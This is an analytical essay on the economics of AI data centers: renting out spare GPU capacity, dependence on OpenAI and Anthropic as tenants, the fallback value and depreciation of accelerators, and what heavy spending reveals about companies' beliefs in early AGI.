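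When a company rents out its GPUs, hardware failures become a commercial problem as well as a technical one. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware. At the same rate per GPU, a lease of 143,000 GPUs would bring nearly 70 interruptions a day. Meta's own researchers restart from the last saved copy of the model, but a paying tenant wants a contract that specifies how fast the owner must replace a broken part, who pays for the lost hours, and whom to call for support at any hour.

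Outsiders also need software they can use without knowing anyone at the company. They need storage, logins and permissions, a way to schedule jobs, tools for diagnosing problems, and documentation for all of it. Banks and hospitals will ask for security certificates from independent auditors. The company must also measure each customer's use and bill for it. Meta already bills millions of advertisers, but it does so through an auction for ad space, which doesn't help it charge for machines by the second.

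A company renting out spare capacity also has to sell the service. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that selling to large businesses was "somewhat of a new muscle" for Meta, which has mostly sold advertising. Constantin reports that Meta has hired a former AWS executive. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the rivals Meta would face. Amazon has been building its cloud business since 2006.

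A much quicker route is to rent a whole cluster to a single AI laboratory. With only one tenant, the owner hardly has to isolate customers from each other. The laboratory brings its own software and engineers, and one monthly invoice replaces the billing system. The laboratory has to trust a competitor with its models, but Anthropic already runs Claude on machines belonging to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models.

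This is probably why a newcomer like Meta would start with Anthropic rather than 10,000 ordinary businesses. But the tenants that are easiest to serve are also the most exposed to an AI slump. Hosting models for businesses takes longer to set up, but it spreads the risk across many industries and, according to Zuckerberg, earns a better margin. To do this, Meta needs a model that businesses prefer to the ones they already use.

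### When every owner has spare chips

A company can rent out its surplus capacity while others are short, but companies can't all do this at once because someone has to rent it from them.

Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, examined how much a company in trouble can get for assets that are of little use outside its industry. The best buyer for a steel mill is another steelmaker, which knows how to run it. But whatever hurt the first steelmaker, such as a collapse in steel prices, has probably hurt the second as well. The second may still believe that the mill will be worth a lot one day, but it has little cash, and banks won't lend to it. Competition law may also prevent the sale if the one healthy rival is already too large.

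That leaves outsiders, who have money but can't run a steel mill. They have to hire people who can, they can't easily tell whether those people are doing a good job, and they worry about paying too much, so they bid low. The seller gets what the mill is worth to an outsider, which can be far less than the best user could earn from it, even during the slump.

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether companies get into trouble together. Suppose a cluster would earn $60 million a year from another AI company and $20 million from the best user outside AI, perhaps a firm that runs engineering simulations. Let *q* be the probability that the other AI companies are in trouble when the owner is. The expected rent, in millions of dollars, is

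60 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q*.

The owner can expect $52 million if companies mostly fail for reasons of their own (*q* = 0.2), but only $24 million if they mostly fail together (*q* = 0.9), even with the same chips and technology. Estimating fallback value from today's rents amounts to setting *q* at zero.

The theory has some support from the market for used aircraft, another expensive and specialized asset. *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (Pulvino, 1998) found that airlines short of money sold their planes for about 14% less than the average market price. The discount appeared when the industry was depressed but not when it was booming.

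The theory fits accelerators well, since conventional cloud computing has almost no use for them, but it doesn't fit land and grid connections, which many kinds of business would want. The argument therefore applies mainly to computing hardware, which makes up about two thirds of a site's cost.

Shleifer and Vishny's argument applies more strongly to some owners than to others. It concerns companies whose debts force them to sell, whereas Amazon or Alphabet could keep their chips and wait for demand to return. Waiting is a poor strategy, though, because by then newer chips will do the same work for less. The large cloud companies could also be the financially healthy rival bidders that Shleifer and Vishny say are usually missing, since they know how to run accelerators and have other income. But in an AI slump they would have surplus chips too, so they would bid only for capacity cheap enough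 to be worth using instead of their own.

Lower rents would let some universities, small software companies and drug developers afford computing power that AI laboratories now outbid them for, and existing users would run more and longer jobs. This extra demand would help fill the machines, but a company that built a cluster and rented all of it out at a third of the expected price would still have made a bad investment.

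A late AGI would not by itself make all tenants' demand fall together. If AI stopped well short of human ability but businesses kept paying for coding agents and assistants, the laboratories could keep paying their rent. If one laboratory lost its customers to another, the winner would need the loser's chips, which is the favorable case in the example. The damaging case is that investors, disappointed by progress or revenue, stop funding all the laboratories at once. An estimate of what rented capacity would earn without AGI has to average over all these cases, and the last is not remote when the same two companies rent so much of the capacity.

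### Two tenants in most of the order books

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of 2 November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic is growing very fast, so it won't need 13 years, but it must keep growing or keep raising money to pay. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are $276 billion, less than a third of the total.

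OpenAI's contracts are on a similar scale. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to spend $38 billion with AWS, and added $100 billion to that in February 2026. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth about $300 billion. Oracle's total backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025.

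Together with Anthropic's minimum commitments, these total roughly $1 trillion. The backlogs of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle total about $2.3 trillion, so two companies account for somewhat over 40% of the orders. The figures come from different dates, and some of the money has already been spent, but the sum also leaves out OpenAI's contract with Google, whose size neither company has disclosed.

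The contracts protect providers against some risks. Anthropic owes Microsoft the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so Anthropic would bear the loss from a small drop in Claude's popularity. But providers can't collect more than a customer has. If an AI lab couldn't raise its next round of funding, its providers would have to either accept less money or cut it off and look for new customers while many other companies were also trying to rent out spare chips.

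Even without a crisis, the plans behind these orders can change quickly. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second isn't simply a cut, but the change would matter to a company that had planned to rent out capacity based on the first.

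Several companies that rent computing capacity to AI laboratories also own part of those laboratories. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft has one in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest in OpenAI as well. If the laboratories got into trouble, these companies would lose both rent and the value of their shares. The laboratories also, in effect, pay some of the rent with money these companies invested in them.

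The leases also overlap, which makes total demand hard to judge. Meta rents from CoreWeave, Nebius and Google while considering renting to Anthropic. Google rents from SpaceX, and Constantin reports that Google has been rationing Meta's access to Gemini because it can't serve all the demand. When Google rents GPUs from SpaceX to serve one of its own customers, both companies count the same customer's demand. The shortage is real, but adding up the demand reported by every company that rents out capacity would exaggerate it.

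### Microsoft on both sides of the trade

Microsoft has tried harder than most to avoid depending on one tenant, and Nadella cited this as a reason it gave up sites in 2024. He told Dwarkesh Patel that serving a single large customer was hardly a business, and that such a supplier might as well merge with its customer.

Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated in March 2025 that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They attributed this partly to a decision not to support additional training for OpenAI. Google took over some of the leases in Europe, and Meta took over some in the United States. Microsoft also gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Oracle won much of the business.

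A year later, capacity moved in the opposite direction. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas. Later that month, the developer, Crusoe, announced that it would build about 900 MW there for Microsoft. In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took capacity that another developer, Nscale, had first planned for OpenAI.

Both episodes support the idea that unwanted AI capacity finds a new user, but both happened under favorable conditions. In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft was pulling back while its competitors were hurrying to build, and in 2026 OpenAI stepped back from particular sites while Microsoft couldn't meet its own customers' demand. Most of what changed hands was also land, power and buildings still under construction. Nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for several gigawatts of installed, aging chips while the other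 large users were also cutting back.

Microsoft's caution had limits. A year after the pullback, OpenAI still made up nearly half of its backlog, and by the end of 2025 Microsoft was renting large amounts of capacity from neoclouds to make up for data centers it hadn't built. If demand fell, Microsoft could let those leases expire and keep its own data centers full, leaving part of the surplus with the neoclouds, which have far fewer alternatives.

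### Who could use the chips for something else

The table compares what the companies could do with their accelerators if AI laboratories needed fewer of them. The backlog shares are rough, for the reasons already given, and those for Oracle and CoreWeave date from late 2025.

| Company | Its own uses for accelerators | Other customers | OpenAI and Anthropic in its backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shopping, advertising, Alexa | Very broad cloud business | About 43% |
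| Microsoft | Copilot, GitHub, Bing | Very broad cloud business | About half |
| Alphabet | Search, YouTube, advertising, Gemini | Broad cloud business | About 23% for Anthropic; OpenAI's share undisclosed |
| Meta | Advertising, feeds, Meta AI | No tenant announced for raw capacity | None announced |
| Oracle | Few; its databases and business software run mainly on CPUs | Many software customers, few large users of accelerators | About 57%, from OpenAI alone |
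| CoreWeave | None | A few large tenants, including Meta and Microsoft | About 40%, from OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own models | Could sublet, mostly to each other's suppliers | Not applicable |

Alphabet seems best placed to use spare capacity, because it has several very large products that already run on its chips and a cloud business that can rent out the rest. Amazon and Microsoft have fewer uses of their own but more cloud customers. The table overstates their exposure, because many ordinary customers pay month by month and never appear in a backlog. Meta isn't exposed to default by an AI laboratory, but it has only one proven use for a surplus, and the returns from that use diminish steeply.

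Shleifer and Vishny's argument applies most directly to Oracle and CoreWeave, since both have borrowed heavily to build for a few tenants. CoreWeave's lenders have secured loans on its GPUs and on its customers' contracts. In an AI slump, the contracts and the resale value of the GPUs would weaken together, so having both protects lenders less than it appears to.

AI labs have the fewest alternatives if they end up with spare capacity. SpaceX found two tenants for its GPUs, but that was during a shortage, and one of the tenants was Anthropic, also an AI lab. If a lab needed to sublet because the whole industry had disappointed its investors, it would be offering chips to companies that also had spare capacity.

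These differences affect whose beliefs the spending reflects. Oracle's capex grew largely because OpenAI placed an enormous order. To accept it, Oracle's executives had to believe that OpenAI could keep paying for several years, but they didn't need an opinion on when AGI will arrive.

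## How much of the cost the fallback uses can recover

Spare AI capacity will probably always find a use, but that use can leave most of the data center's purchase price unrecovered. Once the data center exists, that money is already spent, so its owner should accept any job that pays more than it costs to run.

*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) models a site with one megawatt of server power that answers AI requests. Ten racks of 72 GPUs each cost $39 million, the facility $11 million, and the network and storage $1.8 million. Kingsley spreads this $51.8 million over four years in equal payments that include an 11% annual return for investors, which comes to $16.7 million a year. Electricity, staff, software and water add $2.4 million a year, so these payments make up 87% of the cost of inference.

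The site sells about 12.3 trillion tokens a year, which bring in $6.1 million at Kingsley's assumed price of 50 cents per million. Running costs are only 20 cents per million, so the operator is right to keep the machines on. But that leaves $3.7 million toward a capital bill of $16.7 million, or about 22% of it. To cover all its costs, the operator would have to charge $1.56 per million.

Kingsley assumed the prices of both the racks and the tokens, so the size of that loss is only an illustration. The 87% figure for capital's share is more reliable. The model lists a 15% resale value after four years but doesn't seem to deduct it, and it writes off the building as fast as the chips. Correcting either problem lowers capital's share only to about 86%.

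### User cost and fallback value

Economists call the amount an asset must earn in a year its user cost:

user cost = (*r* + *d*) × *K*

Here *K* is the asset's value at the start of the year, *r* is the return its owners require, and *d* is the share of its value it loses during the year. Running costs are additional.

A GPU costs roughly $36,000 as part of a GB200 rack. If its owners require a 10% annual return and it loses 25% of its value in the first year, it must earn $12,600 that year, or $2.05 an hour if customers use it 70% of the time. A year later the GPU is worth $27,000 and, at the same rates, needs to earn only $9,450, so the owners can cut the rent by a quarter and still get their 10% return. If the GPU loses half its value in the first year instead, it must earn $21,600, or $3.52 an hour. $36,000 spent on a building that loses 5% of its value a year needs to earn only $5,400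 in the first year.

User cost covers a single year. The fallback value, *F*, covers the whole working life: it is the present value of what the capacity earns from fallback uses, per dollar spent on it. For capacity that costs *C* and works for *T* years,

*F* = (1/*C*) × [sum over years *t* = 1 to *T* of (revenue − running cost) / (1 + *r*)^*t* + resale value / (1 + *r*)^*T*]

Annual revenue is the hourly rent times the hours in a year times utilization, the share of those hours that customers pay for. An *F* of 1 means that revenue from the fallback uses covers the full cost and the required return. At 0.4, 60% of that total has to come from other sources.

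Suppose a new GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network and site, and $3,400 a year to run, which is close to Kingsley's figure. In the starting case, it rents for $3.50 an hour, customers use it 80% of the time, and it works for five years. Rents fall by 20% a year, and the owners require a 10% return. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions it names.

| Case | Fallback value, *F* |
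|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.04 |
| Rent starts at $8, about the list price of a B200 in November 2026 | 2.72 |
| Rent starts at $1.75 | 0.39 |
| Customers use it 60% of the time | 0.72 |
| It works for three years | 0.84 |
| Rents fall by 35% a year | 0.75 |
| $1.75, 60% and three years together | 0.21 |

The table leaves out the site's value at the end. If the site accounts for $15,000 of the cost and loses 5% of that a year, including its remaining value adds between 0.14 and 0.19 to each figure.

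Price matters most in this example, and halving it cuts *F* by more than half because the running costs stay the same. It is also the hardest input to forecast. An owner who expects today's shortage to last can honestly estimate that the capacity will earn back almost three times its cost, while one who expects a glut can estimate only 0.2 times for the same machine.

Utilization is lower than it looks from outside. In Kingsley's model the machines are on all year, but the operator sells only 60% of what they could produce at full speed. Gaps between jobs account for 15 percentage points of the shortfall, and capacity held back for sudden bursts accounts for another 10. Maintenance, late answers and similar problems account for the rest. Sharing the site among eight customers whose demand is only loosely related could raise the figure to 67%, but sharing gains nothing if their demand rises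 and falls together. The same problem limits what owners can expect from renting out spare chips in a slump.

### Rents since 2023

The H100 has the longest useful record of rents among recent chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average rent fell by about a third each year, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. Customers who committed for a year paid less, and their rents fell more slowly, by about a fifth each year, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to about $1.70 in October 2025.

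H100 rental prices bottomed in October 2025, the same month Zuckerberg described his worst case to analysts. By February 2026, H100s available without a long commitment had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, the popularity of open models, and AI labs spending newly raised money. One-year contracts reached about $2.35 an hour in March, 38% above their low. If rent reflects value, the H100 gained value over those five months, so its *d* was negative.

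Even much older chips still had a rental price in November 2026. The rents below are median list prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, and the memory bandwidths are from Nvidia.

| Chip | Rent, $ per hour | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Rent per terabyte per second, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| A100 | 1.94 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| H100 | 3.92 | 3.4 | 1.17 |
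| H200 | 4.61 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| B200 | 7.99 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| B300 | 9.32 | 8.0 | 1.17 |

Customers pay about the same per unit of memory bandwidth for every generation of chip. This makes sense if they mostly use the chips to generate answers, because the time it takes to read the model from memory limits the speed of that work. An old chip is therefore cheap to rent mainly because it has less bandwidth. Its rent can hold up for years while bandwidth is scarce, but once enough new chips make bandwidth cheap, rents for all generations should fall together.

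List prices overstate what owners receive, though. In mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The V100's list price of 99 cents an hour is especially doubtful. Second-hand V100s sell for about $60, so at that rent a chip rented around the clock would earn back its purchase price in less than three days. Either few people pay the list price, or most of it covers the rest of the server, the power and the service.

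The shortage had not eased by the end of November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. Age still lowered prices for the oldest chips. Sarı's median price for chips from before 2020 fell by 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

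*F* can clearly exceed 1 at such prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that new data centers typically earn back their cost within a few quarters, which would make short working lives much less worrying. At $8 an hour, the $50,000 GPU in the example would earn back its cost in just under a year. At a starting rent of $3.50 an hour, it would take a little over three years, and any return would depend on what the GPU earned after that.

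A more pessimistic report, summarized by TrendForce, appears to overstate the rent an A100 needed to break even by a factor of eight. It claims that the GPU was priced at $199,000 in 2020 and needed to earn about $4 an hour for five years, when average rents were only $2.40 and later $1.65. But $199,000 was Nvidia's price for a system with eight A100s, so each GPU needed about 50 cents an hour on the same reasoning. Many A100s probably earned back their costs, even after power, financing and idle time.

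### What a used accelerator sells for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected second-hand prices for two older chips. The A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026, an average loss of 27% a year. The V100 fell from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60, an average loss of 48% a year.

They also fitted a curve in which chips lose value faster as they age. That pattern is plausible, but the early part of the curve is close to a guess because almost nobody sells these chips in bulk during their first three or four years. For May 2024, the curve gives a V100 price of about $700, more than three times the $215 that Cao and colleagues themselves paid that month.

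Newer chips have held their value better. Cao and colleagues put a used H100 at $18,500. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for a new one in 2023, so the loss since then has been roughly 16% a year. Barkr, which tracks the second-hand market, reports that resale prices rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026, comparing each model with itself. V100s lost about two thirds of their value over the same months, so the increase must come from later models.

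In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes a chip's resale price from its value in use, meaning what it earns inside the company that owns it. A GPU that ranks Meta's ads could be worth much more to Meta than to a second-hand dealer. But outsiders can't see value in use, and the estimates come from managers who tend to be optimistic. Second-hand prices may be too low, because the market is thin and one large owner selling in a hurry could push them down a long way.

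Cao and colleagues tested the V100's usefulness directly by building a cluster of 128 of them entirely from second-hand parts, including the motherboards and network cards, and using it to serve language models for a year. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s.

The old hardware was fairly reliable. Of 58 incidents that interrupted service during the year, 50 needed only a reset. The team had to replace five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. With software written for it, the cluster processed 224,000 tokens a second on a model with 8 billion parameters, about 3.6 times as many as a single B200. On a 70-billion-parameter model it processed only 1,500 tokens a second, compared with 37,000 for the eight B200s.

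With the larger model, the V100 cluster used about 40 times as much electricity per token as the B200 system. Its running cost ranged from 7 cents per million tokens at Chinese power prices to 28 cents at Brazilian prices, compared with 1 cent or less for the B200s. Brazil's power is 90% renewable, so clean electricity isn't necessarily cheap enough to offset the cluster's higher consumption. On an ordinary grid, the V100s also produced about 40 times the carbon emissions per token.

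Cao and colleagues calculate that over three years at Chinese power prices, the cluster would serve the larger model for 12 cents per million tokens, compared with 17 cents for the B200s. But they count only the price of the V100s, while the B200 price includes the whole system. Using the full $22,000 raises the cluster's cost to 22 cents, more than the B200s even at Chinese power prices. For the small model, the cluster's cost is still about a fifth of a B200's, even at American power prices. Neither comparison includes staff costs, which would probably be higher for the cluster because old machines need more attention.

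A V100 from 2018 can still do useful work, but whoever buys it used gets most of the benefit. The company that paid $10,000 for it would recover 2% of that by selling it at the 2024 price. Satya Nadella told the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, and this cluster supports his claim. But as Rajgopal points out, the fact that a chip still works doesn't prove that buying it was a good investment.

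### How long the companies expect servers to last

Company accounts provide another estimate. Under straight-line depreciation, a company divides an asset's cost by its expected life and deducts the result from profit each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the expected lives that companies use for servers, a category that includes accelerators.

| Company | Expected life of servers | Most recent change listed | Effect in first year |
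|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, some equipment 5 | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None | — |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None | — |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2023 | $20 million less expense |

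On the same day, Meta lengthened the useful lives it assumes for depreciation and Amazon shortened its own, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The investor Michael Burry sees the longer lives as a way to inflate profits. He estimates that the large companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is nearly $60 billion a year, compared with about $116 billion of annual depreciation at four of them in mid-2026, according to 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*.

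Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded by Burry. An accounting life is the time a company plans to use the equipment, so two companies can use different lives for the same server and both be right. A company that assumes too long a life also has to record extra charges later, as Amazon did when it retired some equipment early and recorded about $920 million. Cooper accepts that depreciation in the first years may be too low, because American rules don't require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset over its own life.

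A six-year life matches the physical evidence. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, runs its GPUs hard for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). But straight-line depreciation spreads a server's loss of value evenly over its life. After two years, a six-year schedule leaves 67% of the cost on the books, whereas a chip that loses 25% of its remaining value each year is worth 56% of its original cost. So even if six years is the right life, the accounts can overstate the equipment's value in the early years, when a company that has overbuilt most needs an accurate figure.

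Sites last much longer. The study of Jean Zay assumes the power equipment lasts 25 years and the cooling 20. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's Amy Hood based the company's new 25-year life for data centers on its operating history and expected use. If the cost is spread evenly over those lives, a site loses 4% to 5% of its original cost each year.

### Building two years too early

These rates allow an estimate of the loss in Zuckerberg's worst case, which is building a couple of years too early. Suppose a company leaves everything it built idle for two years. Of each dollar it spent, 60 cents went on equipment that loses 25% of its remaining value each year, and 40 cents went on sites that lose 5% of their original cost each year.

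The equipment's value falls from 60 cents to 45 and then to 33.75, a loss of 26.25 cents, and the sites lose another 4 cents. The total loss is about 30 cents per dollar before financing. If this happened to all of Meta's planned capex for 2026, Meta would face a painful but survivable loss of about $42 billion, or roughly two quarters of operating profit at the $20.5 billion it reported on the day Zuckerberg spoke.

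The 60% equipment share matches S&P Global's estimate for servers at Alphabet, although the other 40% there includes network equipment, which ages faster than a building. Other sources put the equipment share higher, at 68% in Epoch AI's typical site, 75% in Microsoft's latest quarter if all short-lived assets count as equipment, and 79% in Kingsley's model. The next table gives the loss in cents per dollar after two idle years, still assuming that sites lose 5% of their original cost a year.

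| Equipment share of cost | Equipment loses 15% a year | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 30 | 39 | 49 |
| 68% | 22 | 33 | 42 | 54 |
| 75% | 23 | 35 | 46 | 59 |
| 79% | 24 | 37 | 48 | 61 |

The rate at which the hardware loses value matters more than the cost share. The 15% column is close to the rate for used H100s since 2023, and the 35% column is close to the fall in average H100 rents up to late 2025. The 50% column matches the V100's average rate over eight years. A new generation of accelerators would probably lose value at a rate between 15% and 35% in an ordinary market, but even 35% may be too low for a glut, when idle capacity is most likely.

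Financing increases the loss. In the 60% and 25% case, the capacity is worth 70 cents per dollar after two years. If investors require 10% a year, 70 cents in two years is worth 58 cents today, so the full loss is 42 cents. *F* is therefore about 0.58, provided demand arrives on time and the capacity then earns its full user cost. If demand takes four years to arrive, *F* falls to 0.35.

Zuckerberg's argument assumes the machines would be put to other uses in the meantime. To avoid a loss, they would have to earn 27 cents for each dollar originally spent on them in the first year and 22 cents in the second, after running costs. If ad ranking and rentals brought in half those amounts, the loss would shrink from 42 cents to 21.

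A company could also build the data centers early and wait to buy the servers, as Susan Li says Meta intends to do for 2028 and beyond. Two idle years would then cost about 10 cents of the original dollar, including financing, because the 60 cents for equipment would still be unspent. Building early would also save time if demand arrived sooner than expected, since servers take much less time to obtain than a grid connection.

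### The fiber that outlasted its owners

Optimists about AI data centers often compare them to the optical fiber laid during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Telephone and internet companies laid far more fiber than customers needed. Engineers then learned to send many colors of light down one strand, which multiplied the capacity of the fiber already laid and added to the glut. Prices collapsed and many of the builders failed, but most of the fiber stayed in place, and later owners used it to carry the internet's growing traffic.

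The people who paid for it often got little of that value. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and its shareholders lost their entire investment. In 2003 a Singapore company bought just over 60% of the reorganized business for $250 million. The new owners could sell capacity cheaply and still make a profit because they had paid a small fraction of what the network cost to build.

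Delay alone would have made many of these investments unprofitable. At a required return of 10%, a dollar that arrives ten years late is worth 39 cents, so an asset can survive a glut physically and still have a low *F*.

Layers such as land, permits, grid connections and substations are most like the fiber, because they last a long time and a new owner can use them as they stand. Better chips can make an old grid connection more valuable, since each megawatt then produces more computing, just as better lasers let an old strand carry more traffic. Buildings, power systems and cooling plants are less like the fiber, because the owner may have to rebuild part of them for a new generation of racks.

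Much of the money in the telecom boom went into trenches and fiber that would still be useful even if demand took years to arrive. Roughly two thirds of the cost of an AI data center goes into equipment that loses its value too quickly for that. Accelerators are more like the lasers and switches at the ends of the cable, which telecom companies kept replacing. A GPU that loses 25% of its value each year is worth less than 6% of its purchase price after ten years.

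## What spending reveals about beliefs when it pays off either way

A company that expects fallback uses to pay back most of a data center's cost can build it without much confidence in early AGI. An outsider who knows the fallback value, *F*, can work out the minimum confidence needed to justify the decision, but will find it much harder to tell how far the leaders' confidence exceeds that minimum.

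### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a company's leaders give to AGI arriving within the equipment's working life, or "early AGI" for short. Each dollar of capacity returns *S* if that happens and *F* if it doesn't. Both are present values, so a return of 1 covers the cost and the profit that investors require. Building is worthwhile when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* ≥ 1

Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

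*p*\* = (1 − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose *S* is 3. If *F* is 0.2, the company gains $2 on each dollar when AGI comes early and loses 80 cents when it doesn't, so it should build if *p* is at least 29%. If *F* is 0.8, the loss is only 20 cents and *p*\* falls to about 9%. Once *F* reaches 1, *p*\* is zero, and the company should build even if its leaders think early AGI is impossible.

| Fallback value, *F* | *p*\* if *S* = 1.5 | *p*\* if *S* = 3 | *p*\* if *S* = 10 |
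|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows what *S* is. AGI could bring large profits to whoever owned scarce accelerators, but competition could also push the price of AI work down towards its running cost, or governments could take much of the gain. If *S* is 10, a company should build once *p* passes about 8%, even when fallback uses return only 20 cents on the dollar. A company that spends heavily on equipment with few other uses may therefore believe AGI is close, or may only see a small chance of a huge payoff.

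The model that Wachter and Wachter use to infer productivity from investment has the same ambiguity. The possibility of a boom, a sudden jump in AI productivity, multiplies the expected return on new capital by (1 − *p*) + *pM*, where *p* is the probability of a boom and *M* is how much a boom would multiply that return. A 50% chance of doubling the return gives a factor of 1.5, and so does a 5% chance of multiplying it by 11, so a company would build the same amount in both cases. Wachter and Wachter treat the recent surge in investment as a response to a boom that has already happened, and use it to estimate that boom's size. For the next two years, they assume a 50% annual chance of another boom, as the most uncertain case. Because that probability is an input to their model, it shouldn't be quoted as a finding from the spending.

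An outsider who sees a company build learns only that *p* is at least *p*\*. The point where the company stops could reveal more. Each additional dollar usually has a lower *F* than the one before, so a company free to buy as much as it liked would stop when *p*\* for the next dollar rose above its leaders' *p*. Wachter and Wachter rely on this when they assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even. But Susan Li said on Meta's July 2026 call that the company was short of supply and had profitable uses for more computing power. If a company stops because it can't get more chips or electricity, outsiders don't know how much it would have bought.

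### How far the spending should move an outsider

An outsider who treats the decision to build as evidence needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the spending is if the leaders expect early AGI than if they don't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts out 25% confident that the leaders expect early AGI has prior odds of 1 to 3. A ratio of 1.2 makes the odds 1.2 to 3, or about 29%, and a ratio of 5 makes them 5 to 3, or about 63%.

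The ratio depends on *p*\*. Suppose leaders who expect early AGI all give it at least a 50% chance, and the others' probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 50%. With *S* at 3, everyone in the first group builds. If *F* is 0.8, the 82% of the others whose *p* is above 9% also build, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.82, or about 1.2.

If *F* is 0.2, only 43% of the others build, so the ratio rises to 2.3 and the outsider's belief to 44%. For the ratio to reach 5, *p*\* would have to be 40%, for example because *F* was 0.2 and *S* was only 2.2. So spending is strong evidence of belief when the fallback is poor and the payoff from early AGI is fairly modest. People who think AGI would be immensely valuable should draw weaker conclusions from the spending, because on their view even a doubter has reason to build.

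Five companies are building at once, but their decisions probably contain little more information than one or two independent decisions would. The companies follow the same research and watch each other's budgets, and some of them rent capacity from each other. If they had decided independently, five likelihood ratios of 1.2 would multiply to about 2.5 and raise a 25% belief to 45%.

### From the leaders' beliefs to the truth

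Even knowing exactly what the leaders believe wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive. They see unreleased models and internal results before outsiders do, so their beliefs should be some evidence. But their companies benefit from optimism about AI, and people who doubt the technology seldom end up running an AI company.

Suppose an outsider gives early AGI a 20% chance, and thinks leaders would have a 45% chance of expecting it if it were coming and a 20% chance if it weren't. These figures give the 25% prior used above that leaders expect early AGI.

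| What the outsider learns | Chance that leaders expect early AGI | Chance of early AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 20% |
| Companies spend heavily; ratio of 1.2 | 29% | 21% |
| Companies spend heavily; ratio of 5 | 63% | 28% |
| Leaders certainly expect early AGI | 100% | 36% |

The numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice would produce the same loss at each step. An outsider who doubts the leaders' judgment should update their view even less. If leaders were just as likely to expect early AGI when it wasn't coming as when it was, their spending would provide no evidence about whether early AGI was coming, even if it clearly revealed what they believed.

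### Why low spending would be stronger evidence

Some skeptics of short timelines compare AI investment to chess. In the 1990s, a computer that couldn't play chess well would have been strong evidence that AGI was not about to arrive. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and AGI didn't follow. In the same way, the skeptics argue, low spending would count heavily against short timelines, while high spending counts only a little in their favor.

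The likelihood ratio supports this argument when *F* is high. Suppose 95% of leaders who expect early AGI would build, as would 80% of those who don't. Seeing a company build raises the outsider's belief that its leaders expect early AGI from 25% to 28%. Only 5% of leaders who expect early AGI would hold back, compared with 20% of the others, so seeing a company hold back gives a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the belief to 8%. The outsider should expect to see the company build about 84% of the time, which makes the small rise much more likely than the large fall. The two cancel out on average, so this doesn't bias the outsider towards long timelines.

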